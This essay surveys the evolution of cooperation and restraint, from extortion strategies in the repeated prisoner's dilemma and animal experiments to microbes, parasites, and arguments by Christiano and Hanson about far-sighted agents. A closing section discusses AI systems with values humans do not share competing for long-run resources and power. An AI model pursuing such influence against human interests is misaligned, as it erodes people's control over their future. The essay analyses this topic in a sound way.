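A long future deters cheating only if cheats have to keep playing with the partners they cheated. Brembs describes a 1993 model by Magnus Enquist and Olof Leimar in which a defector can leave and look for somebody new to exploit. Suppose cooperators earn 1 a round from each other, and a defector earns 2 from a cooperator before moving on. If finding a new partner takes three rounds, the defector earns 2 every four rounds, or an average of 0.5 a round. Cooperators who search for just as long between partnerships do better than this only if their partnerships last more than three rounds.

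If searching for a new partner takes 1.5 rounds, partnerships must last more than six rounds for cooperation to resist mobile defectors. If it takes one round or less, cooperation cannot resist them however long partnerships last. Brembs reports a model in which cooperators refuse to help anyone they have seen defect. This made mobile defectors less common but did not eliminate them.

### How to extort a cooperator

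Until 2012, most researchers assumed that nobody could force an unfair share out of a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a simple strategy. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that a player can do this by considering only the last round. If s_X and s_Y are the players' average scores over a very long game, X can enforce

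s_X − 1 = χ(s_Y − 1)

whatever Y does. The amount by which a player's score exceeds 1, the payoff for mutual defection, is called the surplus. The extortion factor χ can be any number above 1. If it is 3, X always receives three times as much surplus as Y.

One strategy that achieves this is shown below. The fourth column is X's surplus in the last round minus three times Y's.

| Last round | X's surplus | Y's surplus | Difference | X's chance of cooperating next |
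|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 | 2 | −4 | 1 − 4/26, or 85% |
| Only X cooperated | −1 | 4 | −13 | 1 − 13/26, or 50% |
| Only Y cooperated | 4 | −1 | 7 | 0 + 7/26, or 27% |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After each round, X changes her probability of cooperating by the difference divided by 26, starting from 1 if she has just cooperated and from 0 if she has just defected. Over a long game, these changes average zero, because a probability cannot keep rising or falling forever. The differences therefore also average zero, so X's average surplus is three times Y's. Press and Dyson proved this with determinants, and they call any strategy that enforces such a linear relation "zero-determinant". Tit-for-tat is the fair case, with an extortion factor of 1.

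Y can raise his own score only by raising X's even more. If he always cooperates, he earns 1.91 a round and X earns 3.73. If he always defects, both eventually earn 1. Press and Dyson simulated a Y who made small changes to his strategy whenever they raised his score, against an X with an extortion factor of 5. In every case, Y ended up cooperating fully, earning 1.59 a round while X earned 3.94.

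The extortioner, X, must be willing to wait, since she earns little until Y learns to cooperate. She must also keep to her strategy while he resists. If Y realises that X could change her mind, he may refuse to cooperate in the hope of better terms, which lowers both players' payoffs. Press and Dyson note that his resistance is futile if X has fixed her strategy and is no longer watching the game.

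Experiments with people conflict on whether generosity or extortion earns more. According to *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma (2015)*, an earlier experiment by Christian Hilbe's group found that people cooperated only half as often with extortionate strategies as with generous ones, so generosity earned more. The 2015 paper reports that extortion earned more, and suggests that participants in the earlier experiment may have had too little chance to learn.

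### Why extortioners lose in large populations

Extortion works less well once it spreads, because extortioners meet each other. If each insists on three times the other's surplus, neither can have any surplus, so each earns 1. Someone who always cooperates with an extortioner earns more, at 1.91.

Among unconditional cooperators, extortioners with a factor of 3 spread until they make up about 44% of the population. Both types then get an average payoff of 2.5, compared with 3 if everyone cooperated. This resembles the balance between hawks and doves, but *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012) shows that tit-for-tat, win-stay-lose-shift and permanent defectors can each invade such a mixture.

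In *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, Adami and Hintze (2012) tested a related strategy that holds every opponent to an average payoff of 2. It earns about 2.45 against win-stay, lose-shift, so it wins every match. But it earns only 2 against itself, while win-stay, lose-shift earns 3 against itself. Win-stay, lose-shift therefore drives it to extinction, however common it is at the start. Simulations with 1,024 players gave the same result.

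Winning individual matches matters more in small populations. In a population of one coercive player and one who follows win-stay, lose-shift, the coercive player outscores the other 2.45 to 2. If a second win-stay, lose-shift player joins, the two win-stay, lose-shift players each earn 3 against each other and 2 against the coercive player, for an average of 2.5, slightly more than the coercive player's 2.45.

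Hilbe and colleagues found that, with the payoffs they used, selection favoured extortion only in populations of about ten or fewer. In populations this small, a player can gain by reducing a rival's score even if this lowers her own, because each rival is a large share of her competition. Selection may therefore favour aggression in a contest among a few competitors even if it would not in the same contest among thousands.

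*From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2013) identifies generous strategies as the ones that do well in larger populations. A generous player cooperates fully with anyone who does the same. If cooperation breaks down, she accepts a larger loss than her opponent, relative to what both would earn by cooperating. She therefore never outscores him, but generous players earn the full reward for cooperation when they play each other.

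However, in a large population under weak selection, Stewart and Plotkin's generous strategies resist every rival only if an opponent who causes a breakdown in cooperation loses at least about half as much as the generous player. In a population of three, the opponent must lose at least 80% as much.

Stewart and Plotkin simulated populations of 100 players that started with extortionate strategies and evolved towards generous ones. When the simulations allowed every strategy that depends only on the last round, populations spent over 100 times longer near the most robust generous strategies than they would have by chance. These results are strong evidence against the idea that selection always favours the player who takes the most from each opponent. But the simulations assume that games never end and players meet at random, so they are little evidence of what happens when partners soon part.

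### Extortion that lasts

Extortioners can avoid harming each other if they belong to different populations from their victims. Hilbe and colleagues modelled host animals and the microbes that live inside them, with each host playing against its own microbes. If both populations evolved at the same speed, neither could extort the other. When the microbes evolved much faster, they adapted to the existing hosts, and the slower hosts evolved to extort them. In one case, the hosts received more than 90% of the surplus on average. The hosts gained by evolving slowly, which requires neither foresight nor a low discount rate.

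The other escape is for extortioners to recognise and cooperate with each other. Adami and Hintze found that coercive players who do this displace permanent defectors once they exceed 20% of the population. Adami and Hintze expect the advantage to be short-lived, because outsiders can imitate the signal these players use to recognise each other. Recognition also helps more cooperative strategies. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018), in *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, studied evolving populations with 164 strategies, along with others that they trained. The strategies that best resisted invasion began with a sequence of moves that let them recognise each other. Selection can therefore produce groups whose members cooperate with each other but not with outsiders.

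### Partners and rivals

In 2018, Hilbe, Krishnendu Chatterjee and Nowak divided many of these strategies into partners and rivals. Partners, such as generous tit-for-tat, cooperate fully with each other, and nobody can gain by defecting against them. Rivals, such as extortioners and permanent defectors, make sure no opponent ever earns more than they do. The results on population size suggest that selection tends to favour partners in large populations and rivals in very small ones.

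A player with a longer memory can be both a partner and a rival. Murase and Baek (2023), in *Grouping promotes both partnership and rivalry with long memory in direct reciprocity*, studied "friendly rivals", who cooperate fully with their own kind but never let an opponent get ahead. No strategy that considers only the last round can do this when players sometimes make mistakes. They simulated evolution with longer memories and found that dividing a population into groups favoured both partnership and rivalry.

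More memory does not necessarily give an exploiter an advantage. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues, 2024) identifies the partner strategies for players who respond to an opponent's last several moves. These strategies can sustain cooperation even with an opponent who remembers further back.

### An experiment with blue jays

Animals may discount the future too steeply for any of these strategies to work. *Discounting and Reciprocity in an Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Stephens, McLinn and Stevens, 2002) cites experiments in which the first second of delay reduced the value of food to an animal by as much as half. In *Prisoner's Dilemma and the Pigeon*, Green, Price and Hamburger found that pigeons generally defected even against a computer that played tit-for-tat. Stevens and Stephens (2004) report that blue jays also failed to cooperate in a 1995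 experiment, although they readily cooperated when cheating brought no advantage.

Stephens and colleagues tested whether discounting was the obstacle to cooperation. They placed 16 jays in eight pairs, in neighbouring compartments where the birds could see each other only after choosing a perch. One jay in each pair chose freely between a cooperation perch and a defection perch. The other, a stooge, hopped to whichever perch a light indicated. The free jay earned four food pellets when both cooperated, six when only it defected, two when both defected and none when only it cooperated. By Brembs's formula, a jay facing tit-for-tat should cooperate if its discount factor is at least one half per play.

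In half the treatments, the pellets fell into a transparent box that opened only after every fourth play. The jay could see its winnings but could not eat them sooner by defecting. If the stooge played tit-for-tat and started by cooperating, a jay that cooperated four times would receive 16 pellets, and one that defected four times would receive 12. In the other treatments, the jay could eat after every play.

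The stooge either played tit-for-tat or always defected. Every pair experienced all four combinations in random order. In each combination, the researchers first used payoffs that encouraged cooperation, then switched to the prisoner's dilemma and watched whether cooperation lasted over 1,000 choices.

Cooperation remained high and stable only when the stooge reciprocated and the food accumulated. When the stooge always defected, cooperation fell towards zero whether or not the food accumulated. When the stooge reciprocated but the jay could eat after every play, cooperation declined in five of the eight birds and remained stable in the other three. Letting the food accumulate, which reduced the effect of discounting, therefore helped only when the stooge reciprocated.

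This is unusually direct evidence that impatience can prevent reciprocity, because the researchers changed how delay affected the payoffs without changing the payoffs themselves. But the sample was small, and the stooges had no choice. The free jays did not play tit-for-tat. After cooperating with a stooge that defected, they cooperated again about half the time, which could make them easy to exploit. The experiment shows how jays respond to a reciprocating partner, but it does not show that two jays left to themselves would sustain cooperation.

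Stephens and colleagues acknowledge that cooperation needed special arrangements to be stable, and ask what in nature could reduce discounting enough to sustain it. Later evidence is mixed. Bautista and Martín found no cooperation in coal tits, even in a weakened version of the dilemma.

Rats did better in an experiment reported in *Rats show direct reciprocity when interacting with multiple partners* (Kettler, Schweinfurth and Taborsky, 2021). Each rat met four partners on four consecutive days, and only some of them helped it. On the fifth day, the rat met one of the four again and could give that partner food. The rats closely matched the amount of help they had received from that partner. A rat can follow the rule "help someone who has helped you" without valuing future rewards, so selection might produce reciprocity even in animals that remain impatient.

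## Do populations that use resources slowly survive those that grab them?

Experimenters have produced slow, economical bacteria, viruses that spare their hosts and hens that leave each other alone. Selection favoured restraint in these experiments because of how the experimenters divided up the population. The bacteria evolved restraint even though they can't remember and repay a partner as rats do, and nothing punishes a cell for eating shared sugar too fast. None of these results requires foresight or a low discount rate, so they are evidence about restraint rather than patience.

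### Rate and yield

A cell that uses sugar quickly tends to waste much of it. *An evolutionary perspective on the Crabtree effect* (Pfeiffer and Morley, 2014) compares two ways yeast can make ATP, the molecule that carries energy inside cells. Fermentation makes 2 ATP from each molecule of glucose, and respiration makes about 18. Many yeasts ferment even when they have enough oxygen to respire, most likely because fermentation makes ATP faster.

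The trade-off has a physical basis. According to *Metabolism at Evolutionary Optimal States*, the energy a reaction releases can either go into ATP or drive the reaction forward. If all of it went into ATP, the reaction would stop. The trade-off is less certain for whole cells, which run thousands of reactions, and *An integrative approach to understanding microbial diversity* notes that researchers have not found it in every case.

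Where cells can't make ATP both quickly and efficiently, fast but wasteful cells can outcompete efficient ones when they share food, although the population would be larger if every cell were efficient. Pfeiffer, Schuster and Bonhoeffer (2001) describe this dilemma in *Cooperation and competition in the evolution of ATP-producing pathways*. They therefore treat efficiency as a form of cooperation, and argue that it may evolve where cells live in separate places.

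Suppose a fast cell divides every hour and uses 3 units of food for each new cell, while a slow cell divides every two hours and uses 2. If one of each shares a flask with 120 units of food, there are about 38 fast cells and 6 slow ones when the food runs out. With the same amount of food, a flask that started with two slow cells would reach 62 cells, while one that started with two fast cells would reach 42.

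Now suppose each cell has its own droplet with 60 units of food. The fast cell's droplet ends up with 21 cells and the slow cell's with 31. If an experimenter then pools all the cells and puts each into a new droplet, the ratio of slow cells to fast cells rises by almost half every round. The slow type would grow from 1% of the population to half in 12 rounds.

This works only if the experimenter waits long enough before pooling the droplets. The fast cell finishes its food in about four and a half hours, but the slow cell needs almost ten. If the experimenter pools the droplets after five hours, the slow cell has only about 6 descendants, and the fast type wins again.

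Sharing with even one stranger can also reverse the result. Suppose two cells start each droplet and share 120 units of food. If both are slow, each leaves 31 descendants, but a fast mutant paired with a slow cell leaves 38, so fast cells spread. They cannot spread if the two founders are copies of the same cell at least 40% of the time, because fast cells then waste too much of each other's food. A few slow cells can spread among fast ones only if the founders are copies at least 60% of the time. Between 40% and 60%, whichever type is already common stays common.

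### Droplets, flasks and wells

*Availability of public goods shapes the evolution of competing metabolic strategies* (Bachmann, Fischlechner and colleagues, 2013) compares two strains of *Lactococcus lactis*, a bacterium used to make cheese. The ordinary strain makes 2 ATP from each glucose molecule. A mutant that lacks one enzyme makes 3 but grows more slowly. When the strains shared the same liquid, the ordinary one quickly won. When the researchers started each cell in its own tiny droplet of water, suspended in oil, the mutant took over.

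The researchers also let several strains evolve in droplets and obtained higher-yield mutants with mutations that changed how they took in glucose. This is strong evidence that selection favours efficiency when cells don't have to share food, because the same strains competed for the same food and the only difference was whether it was partitioned. *Double emulsions as a high-throughput enrichment and isolation platform for slower-growing microbes* reports that a newer kind of droplet also favours the efficient strain.

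In *Resource competition and social conflict in experimental populations of yeast*, MacLean and Gudelj set efficient yeast cells against wasteful but otherwise genetically identical ones. Either one type eliminated the other or both survived, depending on how the environment varied over space and time. The two types could coexist when the food supply was seasonal, as predicted by a mathematical model that assumed an intermediate product of metabolism is toxic when it builds up. When experimenters kept yeast for long periods in vessels with a continuous supply of fresh food, the yeast evolved to grow faster but with a lower yield from their food.

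The *Lactococcus* droplets were completely separate while the cells grew, but partial separation can be enough. In an experiment published in 2006, Benjamin Kerr and colleagues grew the bacterium *Escherichia coli* and T4, a virus that infects and kills it, in many small wells and regularly moved samples between wells. When samples moved only between neighbouring wells, selection favoured viruses that infected fewer bacteria and killed them more slowly. When samples could move to any well, selection favoured viruses that entered and left their hosts quickly. These faster viruses won in direct competition but produced fewer offspring overall, because they wiped out the bacteria in a well sooner.

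*Challenges in predicting the evolutionary maintenance of a phage transgene* explains that slower viruses let bacteria multiply before exploiting them, which eventually produces more viruses. However, the population has to disperse and form new groups often enough to stop faster mutants from taking over within each group. If an experimenter mixes the groups too soon, though, the slower viruses will not yet have produced more.

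### When local migration is not enough

*Evolution of Restraint in a Structured Rock–Paper–Scissors Community* (Nahum, Harding and Kerr, 2011) describes an experiment in which local migration alone did not produce restraint. The experiment used three strains of *E. coli*. One produces a poison, one is sensitive to it, and one is resistant. The producer kills the sensitive strain, the sensitive strain outgrows the resistant one because resistance slows growth, and the resistant strain outgrows the producer, as in rock-paper-scissors.

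The researchers tested how fast the resistant strain would evolve to grow. In two treatments, it shared 192 wells with both other strains. Cells migrated only between neighbouring wells in one of these treatments and between any wells in the other. In a third treatment, the resistant strain lived alone in 96 wells, and cells migrated only between neighbouring wells. Every 12 hours, the researchers moved a small sample from each well into fresh food, and each well had a one-in-three chance of receiving cells from another. They ran five replicates of each treatment for 36 transfers, or 18 days.

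The researchers then made cells from the end of the experiment compete against their common ancestor. Cells that had lived with both other strains under local migration competed worst, while cells from the resistant strain that had lived alone competed best, although their migration was just as local.

In a community of poison-producing, resistant and sensitive strains, a fast-growing resistant mutant takes over its own patch and then displaces the neighbouring producers. The producers had been keeping the sensitive strain away, so the sensitive strain moves in and displaces the mutant. When the resistant strain lives alone, fast growth doesn't lead to this displacement, and slow-growing cells have no advantage even if migration is local. Restraint therefore requires both that interactions are local and that overuse damages the place where the overusers and their descendants live.

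Another possible explanation is that useful mutations spread more slowly because the other strains broke the resistant population into isolated patches. In simulations, this accounted for some of the difference at first, but not all of it.

A group can do better when some members cheat than when all show restraint. In *A Mixture of “Cheats” and “Co-Operators” Can Enable Maximal Group Benefit*, MacLean, Fuentes-Hernandez and colleagues (2010) studied yeast that release an enzyme to break down table sugar, along with cheats that eat the resulting glucose without making the enzyme. According to The Scientist's *Cheating yeast help group*, the yeast grew fastest and reached the highest numbers when some of them cheated. Yeast use glucose inefficiently when it is abundant, so the cooperators used it more efficiently when the cheats ate some of it.

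### Hens selected by the cage

Hens caged together may peck each other to death, so farmers often trim their beaks. Choosing the best layers as breeders can make the pecking worse if some hens lay well because they bully their cagemates. In *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, Muir (1996) instead housed each cockerel's daughters together and selected or rejected whole cages for breeding.

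| | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Hens that died within a year | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average days survived in the year | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |

Most of the extra eggs came from hens living twice as long, but their rate of laying also rose by about 30%. Most of the improvement in survival had happened by the third generation, which surprised Muir.

Muir also kept an unselected line of hens in single cages, where 9.1% died in the final year. The selected hens survived about as well in shared cages as the unselected hens did alone. But the experiment did not put unselected hens in shared cages, so better care over the years could explain part of the improvement in survival. The breeder also deliberately selected whole cages, and in nature some other process would have to select whole groups.

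### How deadly a parasite becomes

A parasite that grows faster inside its host usually spreads more easily but kills the host sooner, which leaves it less time to spread. Biologists call the harm a parasite does to its host virulence. In *Adaptation and the evolution of parasite virulence in a connected world*, Wild, Gardner and West (2009) define virulence as the extra death rate, z, that the parasite causes. In their main example, healthy hosts die at a rate of 1 and infected hosts at 1 + z, so an infection lasts 1/(1 + z) on average. The parasite spreads at a rate proportional to 5z/(1 + z).

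If parasites mix freely, selection favours the virulence that produces the most new infections from each infected host:

| Virulence | Rate of spread | Length of infection | Relative number of new infections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The best virulence for the parasite is 1, which doubles the host's death rate. Selection stops there even if the population isn't divided into patches, because the model allows only one infection per host, so a parasite that kills its host too soon limits its own spread. If several strains shared a host, faster-growing strains would have an advantage, like fast cells that share a droplet with slow ones.

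The best-known example is the myxoma virus, which Australian scientists released in 1950 to control rabbits. The first strain killed more than 99% of the rabbits it infected, usually within two weeks. Within a few years, most strains in the wild killed between 70% and 95%, and infected rabbits typically lived for three or four weeks. Mosquitoes carry the virus between rabbits but do not bite dead ones, so rabbits that lived longer spread it more. The mildest strains also spread poorly because rabbits recovered from them too quickly.

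Selection had settled at an intermediate level of lethality, but the virus still killed most of the rabbits it infected. That level did not last, because the rabbits evolved resistance. After seven epidemics in one area, a strain that had killed about 90% of local rabbits killed only about a quarter. Resistant rabbits clear a mild infection quickly, which gives deadlier strains an advantage again. By the 1990s, some wild strains were extremely lethal to laboratory rabbits with no resistance.

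Separation into patches can reduce virulence further. Wild and colleagues modelled patches of up to five hosts and found that selection favours milder parasites when fewer of them move between patches. Offspring that stay put compete with their parent and its other descendants for the remaining healthy hosts, so a parasite gains less by producing more of them. In the cases the researchers plotted, limited movement reduced the virulence that selection favours by less than a third. They warn that selection may favour more dangerous parasites as human activity connects the world.

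### Restraint that loses for hundreds of generations

Werfel, Ingber and Bar-Yam (2015), in *Theory and associated phenomenology for intrinsic mortality arising from natural selection*, studied an extreme form of restraint, dying early and leaving resources for others. They simulated a grid where each square is empty, holds a resource, or holds a resource and a consumer. Resources spread into neighbouring empty squares. Consumers reproduce into neighbouring squares that hold a resource, and may use up the resource in their own square, leaving it empty. They can also inherit a tendency to die before using it up.

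A tendency to die early evolved at every combination of growth and consumption rates that the researchers tried. Longer-lived mutants that they introduced had more descendants than the residents at first, in some cases for hundreds of generations. But the descendants depleted the land around them, and shorter-lived consumers on richer land eventually displaced them.

Werfel and colleagues also introduced single consumers into established populations. A consumer whose descendants could evolve early death took over a population without this ability in about 1% to 3% of trials. Most lineages that start with one individual die out by chance. For comparison, a newcomer of the same type as the residents took over in fewer than one trial in 3,000. In several million trials, no consumer without the ability took over a population that had it.

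The result held under many changes to the model, including sexual reproduction and consumers that moved. It failed when offspring could travel far enough to mix the whole population, and when resources were so plentiful that overuse did no damage. It also applies to land that is already occupied. At an expanding frontier, fast users may be able to leave depleted land behind.

Biologists usually explain ageing without assuming that early death is itself an advantage. Selection is weak late in life, when few individuals are still alive, so genes with harmful late effects can accumulate. Werfel and colleagues think their mechanism also operates, and cite species such as salmon that die after breeding once. But an animal might die after breeding because it put all its energy into a single attempt. The simulations show that selection can favour early death, which many biologists had thought impossible,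 but they are much weaker evidence that real lifespans evolved this way.

The greedy type can lead for hundreds of generations before it loses, so a short experiment may end while it is still ahead. The bacteria in Nahum and colleagues' experiment doubled only about 190 times.

### Evolutionary suicide

When nothing separates the members of a population, selection can favour overuse of resources until the population collapses. Nahum and colleagues use a simple predator-prey model to explain how this begins. Suppose prey would increase by 10% a day without predators, 10% of predators die each day, and each predator has a 0.1% daily chance of catching each prey animal. If every catch produces one new predator, the numbers balance at 100 predators and 100 prey. If predators are twice as likely to catch each prey animal, the numbers balance at only 50 of each.

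If the two kinds of predator live together, the better hunters reduce the prey to 50. The others then catch only half as much as they need to replace their dead, so they disappear, and the predator population ends up half as large as before. A smaller population is more likely to die out in a drought or an epidemic.

The collapse can also be sudden. Suppose the prey cannot recover once fewer than 60 remain, because they have trouble finding mates. The better hunters would still spread, because each catches more than its rivals, but they would push the prey below 60 and then starve. Biologists call this evolutionary suicide. In 2001, the mathematicians Mats Gyllenberg and Kalle Parvinen showed that, in a broad class of models, evolutionary suicide happens only through a sudden collapse like this one, not through a gradual decline to zero.

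Francesca Fiegna and Gregory Velicer observed something similar in 2003 in the soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus*. When its cells starve, they gather and some turn into spores, which can survive until food returns. Fiegna and Velicer added cheats that made few spores on their own but more than their share in mixed groups. Over repeated rounds of feeding and starvation, some cheats became so common that too few spores formed, and whole cultures died out.

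In Werfel and colleagues' simulations, greedy consumers, which never died early, also could not maintain a stable population at 8 of the 25 combinations of growth and consumption rates compared. The extinction of a greedy population helps restraint spread only if a more restrained population survives elsewhere and can move in.

### Why r- and K-selection fell out of favour

An older theory seems to promise slow users an advantage wherever life is crowded. In 1967, the ecologists Robert MacArthur and E. O. Wilson distinguished two kinds of selection, which they named after the terms of a standard equation for population growth:

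dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

In population models, r is a population's growth rate when uncrowded, and K is the largest size that the environment can support. Selection should favour a high r in populations that disasters often cut back, and a high K in populations that are usually near K.

Suppose one type has a maximum growth rate (r) of 0.5 a year and a carrying capacity (K) of 100, another has an r of 0.2 and a K of 150, and the growth of each slows as their combined population rises. When there are 10 individuals in total, the first type grows by 45% a year and the second by 19%. When there are 90, the first grows by 5% and the second by 8%, and the second eventually takes over.

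The second type wins because it can keep multiplying at a level of crowding that stops its rival, not because it holds back. In the predator example, the type that could maintain the larger population lost because the better hunters took the food it needed. A high K is therefore an advantage only if it comes from coping with scarcity rather than from leaving food for others.

Experiments gave the theory some support. In 1981, Laurence Mueller and Francisco Ayala reported that fruit flies from lines kept at low density multiplied faster than flies from crowded lines in uncrowded conditions, but more slowly in crowded ones. Other biologists, notably Eric Pianka in 1970, had extended the theory to predict that r-selection would produce small, short-lived animals with many young, and K-selection large, long-lived ones with few. But when Stephen Stearns reviewed 35 thorough studies in 1977, only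 about half fitted this pattern.

One problem is that crowding does not determine which ages die. Selection favours early breeding when adult mortality is high, but it can favour long-lived adults that spread their breeding over many years when mortality among the young is high and unpredictable. Both can happen at the same population density. Many trees live for centuries but also produce huge numbers of seeds, which puts them at both ends of the scale. Biologists now mostly predict lifespans and breeding ages from death and birth rates at each age, and treat crowding as one influence among several. Robson and colleagues use the same approach to predict discount rates.

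### Kin or groups

Restraint won in these experiments and models when individuals competed mainly with their neighbours, groups mixed little, and overusers or their descendants suffered most of the damage. Biologists agree on much of this but have argued for decades about how to explain it.

In 1962, the zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards proposed that animals limit their numbers for the good of the group. Critics objected that a greedy individual would leave more offspring than its restrained neighbours, so greed would spread within every group. Some biologists later argued that selection between groups could outweigh this advantage, and cited Kerr's viruses and a similar experiment on a moth virus as evidence. They reasoned that the viruses had evolved restraint because it kept their local hosts from dying out.

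Wild and colleagues explain the same results by kin selection. An organism can spread its genes by having offspring or by helping relatives, who carry many of the same genes, and its inclusive fitness counts both effects. When parasites seldom travel, their neighbours are mostly relatives, so a parasite that uses up the local hosts harms others that carry its genes. Wild and colleagues conclude that lower virulence benefits the individual parasite's inclusive fitness, and that biologists need not suppose that groups have adaptations of their own.

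Counting by groups and counting by kin give the same predictions if biologists apply them correctly. In the example with two founders per droplet, a biologist counting by groups would note that fast cells win inside mixed droplets, but droplets with only slow cells produce the most offspring. A biologist counting by kin would ask how often a cell's companion is its copy. Both would find that slow cells can persist at 40% and spread when rare at 60%.

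The remaining dispute is partly about what counts as an adaptation. Wild and colleagues accept that selection can act between groups, but they expect traits to evolve for the group's benefit only if its members have no conflicting interests. Nahum and colleagues find both approaches useful because each draws attention to a different part of the process. In a sharper disagreement, Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and E. O. Wilson argued in 2010 that inclusive fitness theory works only under narrow assumptions, and more than a hundred biologists signed a reply defending it.

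Muir called his method group selection, but the hens in each cage were sisters or half-sisters, so he was also selecting among families. With unrelated hens, he would probably have made slower progress, because the cages would have differed less from one another.

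## Will far-sighted agents outcompete short-sighted ones whatever they value?

Bacteria and viruses evolved restraint without foresight, mostly where something kept them in separate groups. An agent with foresight can choose to save, share or attack according to which will best serve its aims in the long run. In 2013, Christiano argued that selection among such agents would favour only concern for the distant future, not selfish or generous aims.

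### Why the goal should not matter

His argument has four steps:

1. Anyone who wants something from the future, whatever it is, has reason to survive, gather resources and defend them.
2. Agents who plan well will therefore compete in much the same way, even if they want opposite things.
3. Agents who care more about the future will give up more today in order to influence it.
4. If each generation shapes the next according to its own values, influence will gradually pass to those who care most about the distant future.

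Christiano illustrates the first two steps with a woman who wants to fill the universe with happy people and a rival who wants to fill it with copies of himself. If she began by making people happy while he expanded, he would end up controlling almost everything. She would do better to gather resources as he does, or to join with others to stop him, and then use what she gained to make people happy later. Until then, an observer might not be able to tell which of them was the altruist.

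For the third step, he gives examples from finance, family life and politics. Patient investors accumulate more wealth. People who care about the future may have more children to influence it. Someone who cares what government looks like in a hundred years will work on that rather than on winning today's disputes. Only the finance example has much evidence behind it, and even there accurate beliefs can matter more than patience.

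Christiano concluded that, if selection works efficiently, the most influential people in a thousand years will be those who care now about what happens then. Preferences about one's own life would lose influence, because people with only those preferences have no reason to give up anything for what happens after they die.

But selection does not favour every kind of altruist. Suppose two foundations each start with 100 and earn 5% a year. One gives enough to the poor each year that its fund grows by only 3%, while the other gives nothing for 100 years. The first then has about 1,900 and the second about 13,000. The result would be the same if the first were a rich family that spent the money on yachts. Spending now reduces later influence whoever benefits, so giving to people alive today is as much of a disadvantage as spending on oneself.

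### Why history looks different

If Christiano is right, it is odd that billions of years of selection have produced so few far-sighted planners. He thinks this is because evolution could not produce minds capable of such planning. No bird, for example, can work out that raising chicks would serve some distant goal. Animals eat and reproduce because of drives such as hunger and lust, so selection favoured the drives that happened to increase their numbers.

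Christiano sees a similar problem in human organisations. Those that value growth for its own sake expand aggressively, while those that want growth as a means to something else struggle to expand without compromising their values.

People also cannot pass on their values reliably. Children often disagree with their parents, and a foundation has to hire staff to grow, who gradually pull its aims back towards those of the population it hires from.

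Selection for patience can withstand a good deal of unreliable inheritance, but it fails completely if too much wealth passes to heirs who abandon the founder's values. Suppose the patient family that gains 65% on its rivals every 25 years passes a fifth of its wealth in each generation to heirs who are no more patient than anyone else, and that no impatient family ever becomes patient. The patient share of wealth then levels off at about half instead of approaching 100%. If two fifths passes to impatient heirs, the patient share shrinks to nothing, because 1.65 × 0.6 is slightly less than 1.

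Christiano thought machine intelligence could remove both obstacles. Machines might plan over long periods, and whoever designed the next generation might be able to choose its values directly.

### Hanson's forecast and his evidence against it

Robin Hanson makes a similar forecast in *Long Views Are Coming*, but he puts more weight on the ability to plan. Predators evolved brains that could plan over part of a chase. Farmers learned to plan over a year, saving grain for the winter and seed for the spring. Modern organisations can carry out modest plans over a few years but fail badly at longer ones. If competition lasts long enough, Hanson expects it to produce units, such as firms, families, religions or nations, that care about the distant future and can plan for it. He expects those units to dominate.

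Hanson would welcome this, because he thinks neglect of the future is the world's biggest problem. He suspects the main obstacle is poor incentives. A planner can wreck her career with a five-year plan that fails, but she can make a comfortable living from a fifty-year plan that fails after she retires. He suggests using prediction markets, where people bet on future events, to reward accurate long-term forecasts. He also suggests freeing some organisations from close human control and letting selection favour those with longer views, though he admits he is hesitant about creating powerful entities whose preferences differ from those of living people.

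In *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe*, Hanson gives evidence that far-sighted agents are not yet outcompeting short-sighted ones. About 8% of world output goes to projects that cost over a billion dollars each. These usually take years, run late, cost more than planned and return less than they cost. He cites the physicist Freeman Dyson, who found that big, slow projects consistently did badly, while quick experiments often succeeded. Families that become rich also tend to lose their wealth within three generations.

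The record of large projects is stronger evidence against long-range planning than against patience. A patient investor does not need a fifty-year plan, because she can make one-year investments and reinvest the proceeds fifty times, correcting her mistakes as she goes.

Hanson thinks financial returns are stronger evidence. They have long been well above the rate of economic growth, so anyone willing to wait could buy future influence cheaply. If the world's wealth grew by 3% a year, a fund that started with a ten-thousandth of it, earned 5% a year and reinvested everything would own 1% of the total after about 240 years. Individuals die and cannot control what their trustees do, but Hanson asks why religions and nations, which last much longer, do not save more.

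High returns do not prove that people discount the future, because even a family that doesn't discount it at all may want a high return if it expects to be richer later. Part of the return also compensates investors for risk. But an alliance that wanted influence rather than consumption would have less reason to stop saving as it grew richer, so Hanson's question remains unanswered.

He considers three answers. One is that genes still control culture, and sexual reproduction makes people discount the future by about a factor of two per generation, as in Rogers's theory. Another is that people reason so badly about the long term that groups have learned not to trust their plans or let them manage large savings they could steal. The answer he favours is that cultures are learning to act for the long term, but slowly and only in some areas. Religions and ideologies, for example, put great effort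 into converting outsiders and teaching the young. If he is right, selection has produced ways to spread beliefs over centuries but not yet a reliable way to hold assets for that long.

### Copying a rival's strategy

*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) later gave a name to the idea that agents with different goals can compete equally well. Mathematicians use "strategy-stealing" for a proof about games such as noughts and crosses, where an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a guaranteed way to win, the first player could make any opening move and then use the same method. Both would win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such method.

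Christiano's version compares humans with AI systems whose values humans do not share. It assumes that for any strategy such a system could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources has a comparable strategy that would gain them about as much "flexible influence", meaning money, power and other things they can later use for whatever they decide they want. He meant this as an assumption for other arguments. The computer engineer Wei Dai replied that it would be better treated as a goal to work towards.

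One difficulty is that humans want many things now. In his exchange with Dai, Christiano suggested counting only people's preferences about the long term. Rivals who care only about the long term might then gain a one-time advantage, but afterwards the two sides would compete on equal terms.

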